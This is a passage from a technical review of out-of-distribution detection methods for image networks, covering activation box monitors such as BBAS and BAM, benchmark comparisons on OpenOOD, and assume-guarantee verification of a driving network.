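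Classification accuracy rose on five of the eight datasets, by as much as 7.7 percentage points on rocks, and fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses. The gains suggest a second explanation for the better detection. DINOv2 learned from far more images than the small datasets contain, so its guidance may produce better features whether or not the original features had collapsed.

To measure collapse, Yang and colleagues calculate the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If pᵢ is the share of principal component i, the effective rank is

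exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)).

The 90% and 10% shares in the earlier two-neuron example give an effective rank of 1.4. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, but its effective rank was close to the number of training classes on six of the eight datasets. It was 5.2 for six classes of colon tissue and 65.3 for 67 kinds of food. Training with the teacher raised these values to 12.1 and 117.1.

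A low effective rank doesn't reliably predict poor detection, however. The kidney-tissue network had an effective rank of 5.3, yet in the 2025 experiments the Mahalanobis distance detected inputs from other domains with an FPR95 of 3.8%. The rock network had the highest effective rank, 308, but an FPR95 of 44.2%. The rock dataset has only about 1,200 training images, which may explain the poor result, but the theory alone would have predicted better detection for the rock network than for the kidney-tissue network.

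Yang and colleagues also measured how far activation vectors extend outside the main subspace. In 38 of 40 networks trained without the teacher, the vectors for unfamiliar images extended further on average than those for familiar ones. The directions that PCA would discard therefore held some information about whether an image was unfamiliar. This fits ViM's advantage over softmax confidence and energy, though neither paper tests a box monitor.

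### Detection from the weights alone

An informal proposal on an online forum uses the information a network discards to detect unfamiliar inputs, without needing training data. It assumes that training encourages a network to represent differences among familiar inputs in detail and to compress differences among unfamiliar ones. The method changes an input slightly and measures the cosine similarity between an inner layer's activations before and after. If the activations hardly change direction, it treats the input as unfamiliar. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* had earlier addressed detection without sample data.

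The forum post showed results for only four images, including photographs with scribbles over them, far too few to estimate an error rate. One reader objected that a network may well respond strongly to some familiar inputs and weakly to others. This can happen in the slides' network. For the training input (0.9, 0.2), the first neuron is inactive before and after a small nudge, so the activation vector points along the second neuron both times. The cosine similarity is therefore exactly 1, and the method would give this training input the highest possible rating for unfamiliarity.

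## Boxes on convolutional and transformer layers: a 2026 method

The 2020 box monitor treats a layer's activations as a list of numbers. But in a convolutional layer, each channel applies the same filter at every position of the image and produces a map of activations. In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues released Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), which summarises these maps before fitting boxes and gives each input a graded score instead of accepting or rejecting it. They also tested it on ImageNet, a scale that Henzinger and colleagues had left to future work.

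### Three numbers per channel

The last convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR images have 512 channels with 4 × 4 positions each, so a box around every activation would need 8,192 intervals per layer. BBAS keeps only three numbers from each channel:

- the activation fraction, which is the share of positions where the channel is active
- the smallest value in the map
- the largest value in the map

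This leaves 1,536 numbers per layer. After ReLU, the minimum is 0 in any channel with an inactive position, so it is most useful for pre-activations, which the paper's mathematical appendix uses.

None of the three numbers depends on where in the map a value occurs. Yahiaoui and colleagues want this property because a filter responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears. If a cat moves from the left of a photograph to the right, the high values in the map move with it, and a box with separate limits for each position might wrongly flag the photograph as out-of-distribution.

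Suppose a channel has two positions, and the training maps are (3, 0) and (2, 0.5). A box on the positions is [2, 3] × [0, 0.5], so it rejects the mirrored map (0, 3). But BBAS accepts this map because it has the same summaries as (3, 0).

The summaries can also flag maps that the larger box accepts, whereas dropping neurons can only remove warnings. If the training maps are (3, 0) and (0, 3), each position ranges from 0 to 3, and the box on the positions accepts both (0, 0) and (3, 3). But every training map has a maximum of 3 and a minimum of 0, so BBAS finds an exceedance in both maps: the maximum of (0, 0) is too low, and the minimum of (3, 3) is too high.

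BBAS loses the spatial arrangement within each map, so it doesn't record which channels were active in the same place. An image with its parts in the wrong places could therefore have normal summaries. The loss is smaller in deep layers, where each position depends on a large part of the image, so its value may already reflect the arrangement.

ResNets perform a similar reduction by averaging each channel's final map. These averages form the penultimate layer, which feeds the output layer. A 4 × 4 map with a 1 at every position has the same average as a map with a single 16 and fifteen zeros. Their activation fractions are 100% and 6%, and their maxima are 1 and 16, so the BBAS summaries distinguish maps that have the same value in the penultimate layer.

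### Separate values for clustering and for boxes

BBAS clusters each class's training images by their activation fractions, then fits the boxes to all three summaries and the penultimate layer, whereas the 2020 monitor clusters the same vectors that it encloses in boxes. BBAS uses activation fractions to group images that activate similar sets of neurons, because a box around such a group crosses fewer of the boundaries where neurons switch on or off.

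The clustering is agglomerative, so it starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Under complete linkage, the distance between two clusters is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. Single linkage uses the smallest distance.

Suppose the current clusters on a line are {0, 1, 2}, {3.2} and {5}. Single linkage merges the first two because their closest points, 2 and 3.2, are only 1.2 apart. Complete linkage uses the farthest points, which are 3.2 apart for those two clusters, so it merges {3.2} and {5}, which are 1.8 apart. Single linkage tends to build long chains, and a box around a slanted chain contains a lot of empty space. Complete linkage produces more compact groups.

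Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters for each class to the square root of its number of training images, rounded down. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which gives 70 clusters of about 71 images each. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, which gives 22 clusters of about 23.

### Why strict membership would fail

With such small clusters, a monitor that accepted only inputs inside a box would reject almost everything. By the earlier ranking argument, a new image that belongs with a cluster of 71 has a 2/72, or 2.8%, probability of falling outside a given interval, so the upper bound on the false-alarm rate reaches 100% with only 36 watched values.

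If 512 values are independent, the chance that a new image stays inside every interval of its cluster's box is (70/72)⁵¹², or about one in two million. Correlation would raise that chance, but an average of about 14 values would still fall outside their intervals. A monitor that covers two convolutional layers of 512 channels each and the penultimate layer has 3,584 values, and about 100 of them would fall outside their intervals for an ordinary image.

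These figures are approximate because the clustering has already used the training images, some summaries have many ties, and an image may fit another cluster of its class better. But they show why the monitor has to tolerate many exceedances. With √n clusters of about √n images each, the expected exceedance rate per value is roughly 2/√n, so halving it takes four times as much training data. On CIFAR-100 the rate is about 8%.

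### Counting and measuring exceedances

BBAS has two basic scores. The exceedance count is based on how many watched values fall outside their intervals, and the exceedance distance on how far outside they fall. For cluster c and watched value i, let d_{c,i}(x) be the distance from the value to its interval, or 0 if the value is inside. The distance score for class k is

ED(x, k) = min over clusters c of class k of Σᵢ d_{c,i}(x).

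The sum covers all watched layers, so a single cluster has to fit the input in every layer, whereas the 2020 monitor checked each layer separately. The exceedance count also uses the best-fitting cluster.

The simplest version of BBAS scores an input only against its predicted class. The aggregated version uses every class and weights each class's score by its softmax probability p_k:

Agg(x) = Σₖ p_k · S(x, k),

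where S is either the count or the distance. If the network is unsure of the class, the score no longer depends on a single guess.

The two-class network from the 2020 slides, with one box per class, illustrates the scores. The box for A is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51], and the box for B is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. The table gives the scores for the ordinary vector that caused a false alarm earlier and the unfamiliar vector that the monitor correctly rejected. The network predicts A for both, with probabilities of 56% and 51%.

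| Score | Ordinary (0.536, 0.492) | Unfamiliar (0.20, 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Count for A | 1 | 2 |
| Distance for A | 0.016 | 0.31 |
| Count for B | 2 | 2 |
| Distance for B | 0.598 | 0.19 |
| Aggregated count | 1.44 | 2 |
| Aggregated distance | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The strict monitor rejects both vectors. Both scores for the predicted class rank the unfamiliar vector as more anomalous, and the distance separates them especially clearly. But the aggregated distance ranks them in the wrong order, because the ordinary vector is far from the box for B, as it should be, and the network still gives B a probability of 44%.

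Aggregation therefore makes the score depend on softmax uncertainty. When the softmax output is less certain, aggregation gives more weight to classes whose boxes are far from the input, which raises the score. This helps detection if the output is less certain for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

The distance score also depends on the units of measurement. An activation fraction can never be more than 1 outside its interval, but a maximum can be much further out, so channels with large activations can dominate the sum. The count avoids this problem, but a value barely outside its interval adds as much to the count as one far outside.

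### More layers help with far-OOD inputs

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their design choices on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using the exceedance count for the predicted class. They started with the penultimate layer and added convolutional layers, working back from the output. The figures are AUROCs.

| Layers | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
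| + last convolutional layer | 92.94% | 90.25% | 84.74% | 77.73% |
| + last two (default) | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |
| + last three | 95.24% | 90.75% | 90.01% | 77.05% |
| + last four | 95.45% | 90.68% | 89.91% | 76.21% |

On CIFAR-100, three convolutional layers raised far-OOD detection by 6.5 points and lowered near-OOD detection by 2.6. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to edges, colours and short-range textures, which near-OOD images share with the training data. The choice of test images fits this explanation, since CIFAR-10, one of the near-OOD sets, comes from the same larger image collection as CIFAR-100.

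Using more layers also produces more exceedances for familiar images, and the small CIFAR-100 clusters make these more frequent. If near-OOD images have hardly more exceedances than familiar ones in the early layers, including those layers mostly adds noise.

The ensemble version of the Mahalanobis detector, which combines distances from many layers, has the same weakness but much more severely. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it scored 98.21% on handwritten digits but 42.27% on scenery from Places365, which is worse than chance.

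### No summary is best everywhere

The next test fitted boxes to one type of summary at a time.

| Values in the box | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
| Minimum | 94.27% | 90.54% | 86.44% | 77.92% |
| Maximum | 93.29% | 89.72% | 87.50% | 75.83% |
| Activation fraction | 95.83% | 90.15% | 87.18% | 72.06% |
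| All combined (default) | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |

Yahiaoui and colleagues conclude that combining the values consistently gives the most robust performance. The combination has the highest average over the four columns, 87.7%, but the minimum alone reaches 87.3% with far fewer values. The activation fraction alone beats the combination by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 far-OOD, and the penultimate layer alone beats it by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. Combining the values is a reasonable choice for a user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect, but it performs worse than the best single type of evidence when that type is much better than the others.

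The activation fraction's score falls to 72.06% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. The fraction measures how widely a channel is active but not how strongly, and similar objects may activate the same channels over similar areas and differ mainly in strength.

The choice of clustering feature mattered less. On CIFAR-100, clustering by the penultimate layer instead of the activation fractions raised near-OOD detection from 77.45% to 78.82% and lowered far-OOD detection from 88.03% to 86.68%. On CIFAR-10 the differences were at most 0.4 points.

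With complete linkage, more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, where small clusters give unreliable minima and maxima. With single linkage, the number of clusters made little difference. K-means did worse than complete linkage.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared BBAS with other detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. OpenOOD is meant to give every post-hoc detector the same trained networks and test images, because differences in either can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

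The CIFAR tests use three separately trained ResNet-18 networks, with average accuracies of 95.06% on CIFAR-10 and 77.25% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet-1K tests use a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.18%. A smaller benchmark, ImageNet-200, uses 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.

Zhang and colleagues removed test images that overlapped with the known classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

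OpenOOD also supplies separate familiar and OOD validation images for choosing a detector's settings. For the CIFAR tests, the OOD validation images are 1,000 pictures from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories. These categories don't appear in the test, but one of the near-OOD test sets also comes from Tiny ImageNet, so detectors tuned with these pictures get some help. Yahiaoui and colleagues used fixed rules instead of the validation images. Their published ablations use the test sets, but the default settings didn't score highest. The ablations don't cover ImageNet, where BBAS uses only the last convolutional layer and the penultimate layer.

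AUROC is safer than FPR95 for comparing papers here. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite convention for FPR95 to Zhang and colleagues. Yet many of the FPR95 figures it lists for older detectors are identical to those that Yahiaoui and colleagues took from the OpenOOD leaderboard and related papers.

### Results on convolutional networks

These are the average far-OOD AUROCs. RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

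| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.73% | 77.76% | 90.13% | 85.23% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.96% | 82.40% | 93.16% | 90.18% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.72% | 69.39% | 74.72% | 74.25% |
| RMDS | 92.20% | 82.92% | 88.06% | 86.38% |
| ViM | 93.48% | 81.70% | 91.26% | 92.68% |
| SCALE | 86.39% | 81.42% | 93.98% | 96.53% |
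| BBAS count, predicted class | 94.47% | 88.03% | 91.52% | 91.83% |
| BBAS distance, predicted class | 95.15% | 87.26% | 91.35% | 91.20% |
| BBAS count, aggregated | 94.50% | 88.65% | 94.83% | 95.11% |
| BBAS distance, aggregated | 95.08% | 87.55% | 95.07% | 95.13% |

A version of BBAS came first on both CIFAR datasets and on ImageNet-200, while SCALE led on ImageNet-1K. The lead on CIFAR-100 is large, but it doesn't extend to every kind of far-OOD image. The aggregated count beat RMDS by 7 to 9 points on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, but was 2 points behind on scenery (81.46% against 83.40%). This fits the layer tests, because digits and textures differ from CIFAR photographs in simple visual patterns more than scenery does.

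The near-OOD results are less favourable.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03% | 80.27% | 83.34% | 76.02% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 80.18% | 81.57% | 71.10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20% | 58.69% | 61.93% | 55.44% |
| RMDS | 89.80% | 80.15% | 82.57% | 76.99% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 74.98% | 78.68% | 72.08% |
| SCALE | 84.84% | 80.99% | 84.84% | 81.36% |
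| BBAS count, predicted class | 90.67% | 77.45% | 79.91% | 75.54% |
| BBAS distance, predicted class | 90.70% | 77.34% | 79.93% | 74.31% |
| BBAS count, aggregated | 90.74% | 79.96% | 83.58% | 78.60% |
| BBAS distance, aggregated | 90.76% | 80.26% | 84.09% | 77.90% |

On three of the four datasets, both predicted-class versions of BBAS did worse than plain softmax confidence. With aggregation, BBAS matched softmax on CIFAR-100 and beat it on the two ImageNet datasets. Part of this gain probably comes from the softmax probabilities, which the aggregated score uses. On CIFAR-10, BBAS beat nearest neighbours by only 0.12 points, well within the variation between the three training runs.

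Yahiaoui and colleagues say the predicted-class distance is typically slightly stronger than the count, but the count did better in five of the eight comparisons. With aggregation, the distance did better in six of eight. Neither is clearly better overall, and the choice between predicted-class and aggregated scores matters much more on ImageNet.

SCALE's near-OOD result for CIFAR-10, 84.84%, is identical to its result for ImageNet-200, which may be a copying error. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) reran SCALE and got an average of 85.18% over all six CIFAR-10 test sets, which would put the near-OOD figure closer to 83%. The detailed BBAS results also list 98.72% for SCALE on house numbers, higher than any version of BBAS. This figure and the far-OOD average of 86.39% could both be right only if SCALE scored about 60% on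 handwritten digits, so the two figures probably come from different networks.

SCALE's ImageNet-1K result is better supported. A rerun in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives it 77.35% on SSB-hard and 85.37% on NINCO, which average to the same 81.36%. But its advantage over softmax confidence depends on the network. On SSB-hard, the advantage was 5.3 points with ResNet-50 and only 1.6 points with DenseNet-121, another convolutional network.

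### Results on transformers

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. For transformers, they use the output of the last encoder block both for clustering and for the boxes. These results therefore don't involve two of the method's main features, the summaries of convolutional channels and the use of separate values for clustering.

| Detector | ViT far | Swin far | ViT near | Swin near |
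|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.04% | 86.30% | 73.52% | 76.75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.81% | 89.37% | 74.11% | 71.62% |
| RMDS | 92.60% | 92.34% | 80.09% | 78.34% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.60% | 91.49% | 79.04% | 75.18% |
| ViM | 92.84% | 93.20% | 77.03% | 75.24% |
| BBAS count, predicted class | 90.46% | 90.76% | 81.97% | 81.31% |
| BBAS count, aggregated | 92.02% | 92.98% | 82.33% | 83.02% |
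| BBAS distance, aggregated | 92.14% | 93.03% | 81.20% | 82.33% |

ViM remained slightly ahead on far-OOD images, but BBAS had the best near-OOD results of the detectors listed. Unlike on ResNets, the boxes did well here even without aggregation. This is the best evidence that the boxes themselves help with near-OOD inputs, though the experiments don't show why.

On ViT, the near-OOD gain over RMDS came almost entirely from SSB-hard, where the aggregated count reached 77.07%, against 72.87% for RMDS. On NINCO, the two were nearly level, at 87.59% and 87.31%. The weak point for BBAS on ViT was Textures, where the aggregated count scored 87.76%, compared with 91.12% for nearest neighbours.

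Yahiaoui and colleagues had no transformer results for SCALE, but Guglielmo and Masana report some and explain why the method does badly there. SCALE multiplies an activation vector by exp(r), where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. After ReLU no activation is negative, so r is at least 1 and SCALE enlarges the vector. In many transformers, the layer SCALE uses has no ReLU. If its activations are 3, 1, −2 and −3 and the top two count as large, r is −1/4 and SCALE shrinks the vector. Boxes avoid this problem because their intervals can include negative values.

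Averaged over all five OOD test sets, SCALE reached 68.64% on ViT-B/16. Guglielmo and Masana's proposed replacement, which sorts each vector's activations and substitutes the average training value for each rank, reached 81.48%, and BBAS with the aggregated count reached 88.1%. The comparison seems fair, since both papers' results for the energy score average to 72.35% on this network. On ResNet-50, SCALE was the highest of the three at 90.42%, followed by BBAS at 88.5% and the sorting method at 86.55%.

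Such overall averages depend on the averaging method. According to *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), averaging within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups first, rather than weighting all datasets equally, changes CIFAR-100 results by more than one AUROC point. Differences of that size between overall averages in separate papers therefore mean little.

### A close rival and later results

The BBAS tables omit a similar method, neuron activation coverage, by Liu and colleagues. It also treats each neuron separately, but uses a histogram of the training values instead of only their minimum and maximum. A new value gets the highest score if its histogram bin contains many training values, and a lower score if the bin contains few. The method can therefore detect a value in an empty gap in the middle of a neuron's range, which an interval accepts.

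The method multiplies each raw activation by a gradient that reflects the neuron's influence on the output, then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With ImageNet as the familiar data and iNaturalist as the unfamiliar data, this weighting reduced FPR95 in one layer from 35.72% to 16.58%.

Its far-OOD AUROCs are very close to those of BBAS.

| Far-OOD test | Activation coverage | Best BBAS version |
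|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.60% | 95.15% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 86.98% | 88.65% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 95.29% | 95.13% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 93.16% | 92.14% |

Choosing the best BBAS version for each row favors BBAS slightly, but Liu and colleagues chose their settings with OpenOOD's validation images, which BBAS didn't use. They also found that adding earlier layers helped. On CIFAR-100, the last block of layers alone gave 58.37%, and adding the block before it gave 85.25%. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest that future work weight each interval by its channel's importance, and the gain from gradients makes this promising.

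Several results from later in 2026 are as good as or better than those of BBAS on CIFAR. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) describes an ensemble built from one trained network in at most about 100 seconds. The ensemble reached 91.55% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD and 95.09% on far-OOD, compared with 90.76% and 95.08% for BBAS with the aggregated distance. The paper used its own version of ResNet-18, so the near-OOD difference may come partly from the network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how a network's outputs change under small changes to its weights. On far-OOD images for both CIFAR datasets, its offline version beat the OpenOOD baselines in the comparison, but its online version did not beat the best of them.

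Methods that change the training can score higher. LogitNorm, which limits the size of the class scores during training, reached 92.33% on near-OOD and 96.74% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. *AOE* (2026), which adds unfamiliar images to the training data, reached 95.64% and 97.04%. On CIFAR-100, AOE scored higher than BBAS on near-OOD images (88.32% against 80.26%) but lower on far-OOD images (86.04% against 88.65%). OpenOOD's training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images both come from ImageNet, which may help with near-OOD detection in particular.

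### Running time and memory

Building the monitor for CIFAR-100 took about 60 seconds: 46 for running the network on the training images, 14 for clustering and less than 0.1 for calculating the boxes. Scoring the test set took 0.8 seconds on top of the 4 seconds needed to run the network, so the monitor added about a fifth to the running time.

The appendix gives timings only for CIFAR-100. Agglomerative clustering compares pairs of images within a class, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the class size. CIFAR-100 has about 12 million pairs across all its classes, CIFAR-10 about 125 million and ImageNet-1K about 820 million, so clustering could take much longer on the other two.

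The boxes need only modest memory compared with the training data, but the amount is no longer tiny. With 3,584 watched values, the 2,200 boxes for CIFAR-100 contain about 16 million numbers. The network has about 11 million weights, and a nearest-neighbour detector that keeps every training image's penultimate vector stores about 26 million numbers. Like the 2020 monitor, BBAS can extend a box to include a new training image without revisiting earlier images.

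## Box monitors in verification, object detection and changing environments

A box is only a list of lower and upper limits, so a solver can analyze every vector inside it, a graphics card can check thousands of boxes quickly, and a running system can adjust the limits. Researchers have used boxes to prove properties of a driving network, filter the output of object detectors, and add new classes to classifiers after deployment.

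### Proving a property of the later layers

The box monitor developed independently of the 2020 version came from work on proving networks safe. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied an Audi network that takes camera images and outputs the next point a car should drive to. The aim was to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left".

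Nobody can express "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, and exact solvers cannot handle a network with millions of neurons. The method avoids both problems by starting from a layer near the output:

1. Label the training images by whether the road bends right, and train a small classifier, the characteriser, to predict this label from the watched layer's activations.
2. Fit a single box to the watched layer's activations on all the training images.
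3. Ask a solver whether the box contains any vector for which the characteriser answers "bends right" and the remaining layers output "far left".
4. If it contains none, accept the proof on the assumption that activations stay inside the box, and let a monitor check this assumption at run time.

This is called an assume-guarantee proof. The box is easy for the solver to handle because it adds only two linear inequalities per neuron. The remaining layers of the Audi network use only ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values. The question therefore becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem that solvers can answer exactly.

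The alternative is to calculate limits that hold for every possible image, which would make the monitor unnecessary. But these limits are very wide because they must cover even images of random noise. The solver then finds violations that experts dismiss, since no camera would record such images.

The small network from the 2020 slides shows how a proof can fail. Suppose we want to prove that it predicts A for every vector in A's box, [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The score for A minus the score for B is

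(1.1h₁ + 0.2h₂) − (0.1h₁ + 0.8h₂) = h₁ − 0.6h₂.

At the corner (0.30, 0.51) this is −0.006, so the network predicts B there and the proof fails, even though no training vector lies in that corner.

Cheng and colleagues had similar trouble with the Audi network. The bounds given by each neuron's minimum and maximum were often too coarse, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the example, h₁ − h₂ is never below −0.15 in the training data but is −0.21 at the corner. With this extra limit, the smallest score difference is 0.03, so the proof succeeds.

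The monitor also has to check the extra limits. For 40 neurons there are 39, compared with 1,560 for an octagon. But the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the neurons that vary together aren't necessarily neighbours.

### What the proof guarantees

The proof covers every vector in the box, including those from unfamiliar inputs. Empty space in the box therefore has a different effect here than in OOD detection. It makes the property harder to prove, because the solver may find a violation that no real image produces, but it doesn't cause the proof to miss a violation.

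The proof guarantees nothing for inputs outside the box. The monitor flags these inputs, but the car must still respond safely and quickly. At 108 km/h and ten images per second, it travels three metres between images.

The guarantee also depends on the characteriser recognising right bends. If it misses one, the proof doesn't apply to that image, even if the activations are inside the box. Cheng and colleagues therefore reduce the guarantee by the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it. Because this probability is taken over all images, the result can overstate how well the proof covers right bends. If 10% of images show right bends and the characteriser misses 5% of those, the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.5%, but the proof still doesn't apply to 5% of the images with right bends.

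Using training data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left on a right bend, subject to these conditions. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspected the network itself was the reason. The characteriser did little better than chance at detecting some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane. The later layers had apparently discarded that information, so they couldn't even state the property with this method. The results are preliminary, and the paper reports neither solving times nor how often the monitor gave false alarms.

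### Buffers and tolerated exceedances

This monitor extends each interval at both ends by a small buffer, which Cheng and colleagues call δ in their 2023 tutorial. A larger buffer reduces false alarms, but the solver then has to prove the property for more vectors.

In the example, adding a buffer δ to every limit, including the one on the difference, lowers the smallest score difference from 0.03 to 0.03 − δ. The monitor accepts the ordinary vector (0.536, 0.492), which caused a false alarm earlier, only if the buffer is at least 0.016. A buffer of 0.02 therefore removes the false alarm and keeps the proof valid, but the proof fails with a buffer of 0.04.

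Some monitors instead tolerate a few exceedances, which is riskier for verification because a tolerated neuron can take any value. If the example monitor checked only the two neurons and tolerated one exceedance, it would accept (0, 0.48), which the original proof doesn't cover and for which the network predicts B. To restore the guarantee, an engineer would have to prove the property with every permitted choice of neurons left unrestricted, and there are 780 such choices for two exceedances among 40 neurons. As a compromise, the engineer could prove the property for a wider outer box and tolerate exceedances only inside it.

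Other detectors are harder to combine with this kind of proof. A limit on the Mahalanobis distance gives an ellipsoid, which needs a quadratic constraint instead of linear ones. A nearest-neighbour detector accepts a union of balls, one around each training vector. Softmax confidence isn't available for the Audi network, which outputs positions instead of class scores.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyse the system without its perception network and calculate which sequences of network outputs would keep it safe. A monitor can then check the outputs against these conditions, so the method doesn't use activations at all. Its advantage is that it covers the whole system's behaviour over time, whereas the box proof covers one image at a time. They demonstrated it on an autonomous aircraft system.

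### Checking each detected object

An object detector draws a rectangle around each object it finds in an image and assigns it a class. One image may contain a correctly detected car and a camel labelled "pedestrian", so a single warning for the whole image would not show which detection is wrong. *BAM*, short for Box Abstraction Monitors (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024), checks each detected object separately.

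They use Faster R-CNN, a detector with two stages. The first stage proposes 1,000 regions that may contain objects. The second extracts a vector from each region and passes it through two fully connected layers, FC1 and FC2, before predicting the class and adjusting the rectangle. The main experiments fit boxes to the 1,024 activations of FC2:

1. Run the detector on the training images, keep the sufficiently confident detections, and group their activation vectors by predicted class.
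2. Divide each class into clusters with k-means, choosing the number of clusters so that each contains a set number of vectors on average. The tests used averages from 100 to 300.
3. Fit a box to each cluster.
4. Enlarge the boxes to include the nearest vectors outside them, until the monitor accepts 95% of familiar objects.

The run-time check applies the 2020 monitor's test to each detection. The enlargement is essential because without it, by the earlier ranking argument, a new object that belongs with a cluster of 200 would on average fall outside about ten of the 1,024 intervals, or about five if every recorded minimum is zero.

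Wu and colleagues trained detectors on two driving-image datasets, BDD100K and KITTI, with three backbones, the convolutional networks that process the image first. The unfamiliar objects came from MS-COCO, OpenImages and PASCAL VOC. They compared BAM, which leaves the detector unchanged, with VOS, a 2022 method that retrains it with artificial outliers. The table shows FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar objects accepted when the monitor accepts 95% of familiar ones, with VOS first and BAM second.

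| Training data, backbone | MS-COCO | OpenImages | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, ResNet-50 | 48.93% / 37.77% | 41.85% / 31.25% | 53.56% / 47.58% |
| BDD100K, ResNet-101 | 37.27% / 23.41% | 21.26% / 8.52% | 45.70% / 32.47% |
| BDD100K, RegNetX | 42.91% / 38.87% | 34.16% / 26.74% | 46.77% / 47.70% |
| KITTI, ResNet-50 | 15.97% / 3.69% | 7.51% / 1.63% | 19.03% / 5.24% |
| KITTI, ResNet-101 | 6.09% / 4.24% | 2.37% / 2.54% | 14.52% / 8.98% |
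| KITTI, RegNetX | 12.52% / 7.48% | 5.46% / 5.07% | 14.87% / 9.88% |

BAM did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Wu and colleagues report a relative margin of more than 10% in 14 of them, but the improvement exceeds ten percentage points in only seven. The choice of backbone mattered about as much as the choice of method. On BDD100K with OpenImages, BAM's result ranged from 8.52% to 31.25% depending on the backbone.

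Average cluster size made little difference, and in most tests the choice between FC1 and FC2 also mattered little. The monitor's overhead depended on the number of boxes. On KITTI, the monitor increased the running time from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. On BDD100K, with 7,000 boxes for cars alone, it increased the time for an image with 1,000 proposals from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, or 10.5%. Those 7,000 boxes contain about 14 million numbers.

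### Flawed test images and closer rivals

Some of the errors counted in these tests were correct decisions by the monitor. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), the group that developed BAM found familiar objects in 104 of the 1,852 images in the OpenImages test set, which should contain none. These objects made up about 13% of all detected objects, and a monitor that correctly accepted one, such as a car, was marked wrong. Including these objects raised FPR95 by 5.58 percentage points for BDD100K and 9.85 for PASCAL VOC.

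The same paper compares BAM with distance and confidence scores on YOLOv10, a detector that finds and classifies objects in a single stage. It uses PASCAL VOC as the familiar data and OpenImages as the unfamiliar data. The second column leaves out unusual examples of familiar objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Any monitor needs a looser threshold when these are included.

| Detector | FPR95, all familiar objects | FPR95, without unusual ones |
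|---|---|---|
| BAM | 53.06% | 44.79% |
| Nearest neighbours | 53.76% | 44.67% |
| SCALE | 68.03% | 62.96% |
| Softmax confidence | 71.64% | 67.97% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.57% | 84.10% |
| Energy | 93.07% | 93.01% |

Boxes and nearest neighbours performed almost equally well, and both did far better than confidence scores. This suggests that following the local shape of the data matters more than whether that shape is a box. The Mahalanobis distance, which summarises each class by one mean, did badly.

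However, a distance can do much better if it is calculated from a different layer. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) calculate a Mahalanobis distance from the last stage of the backbone, before the layers that serve only the known classes. They then rank each object's distance only against those of familiar objects that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image.

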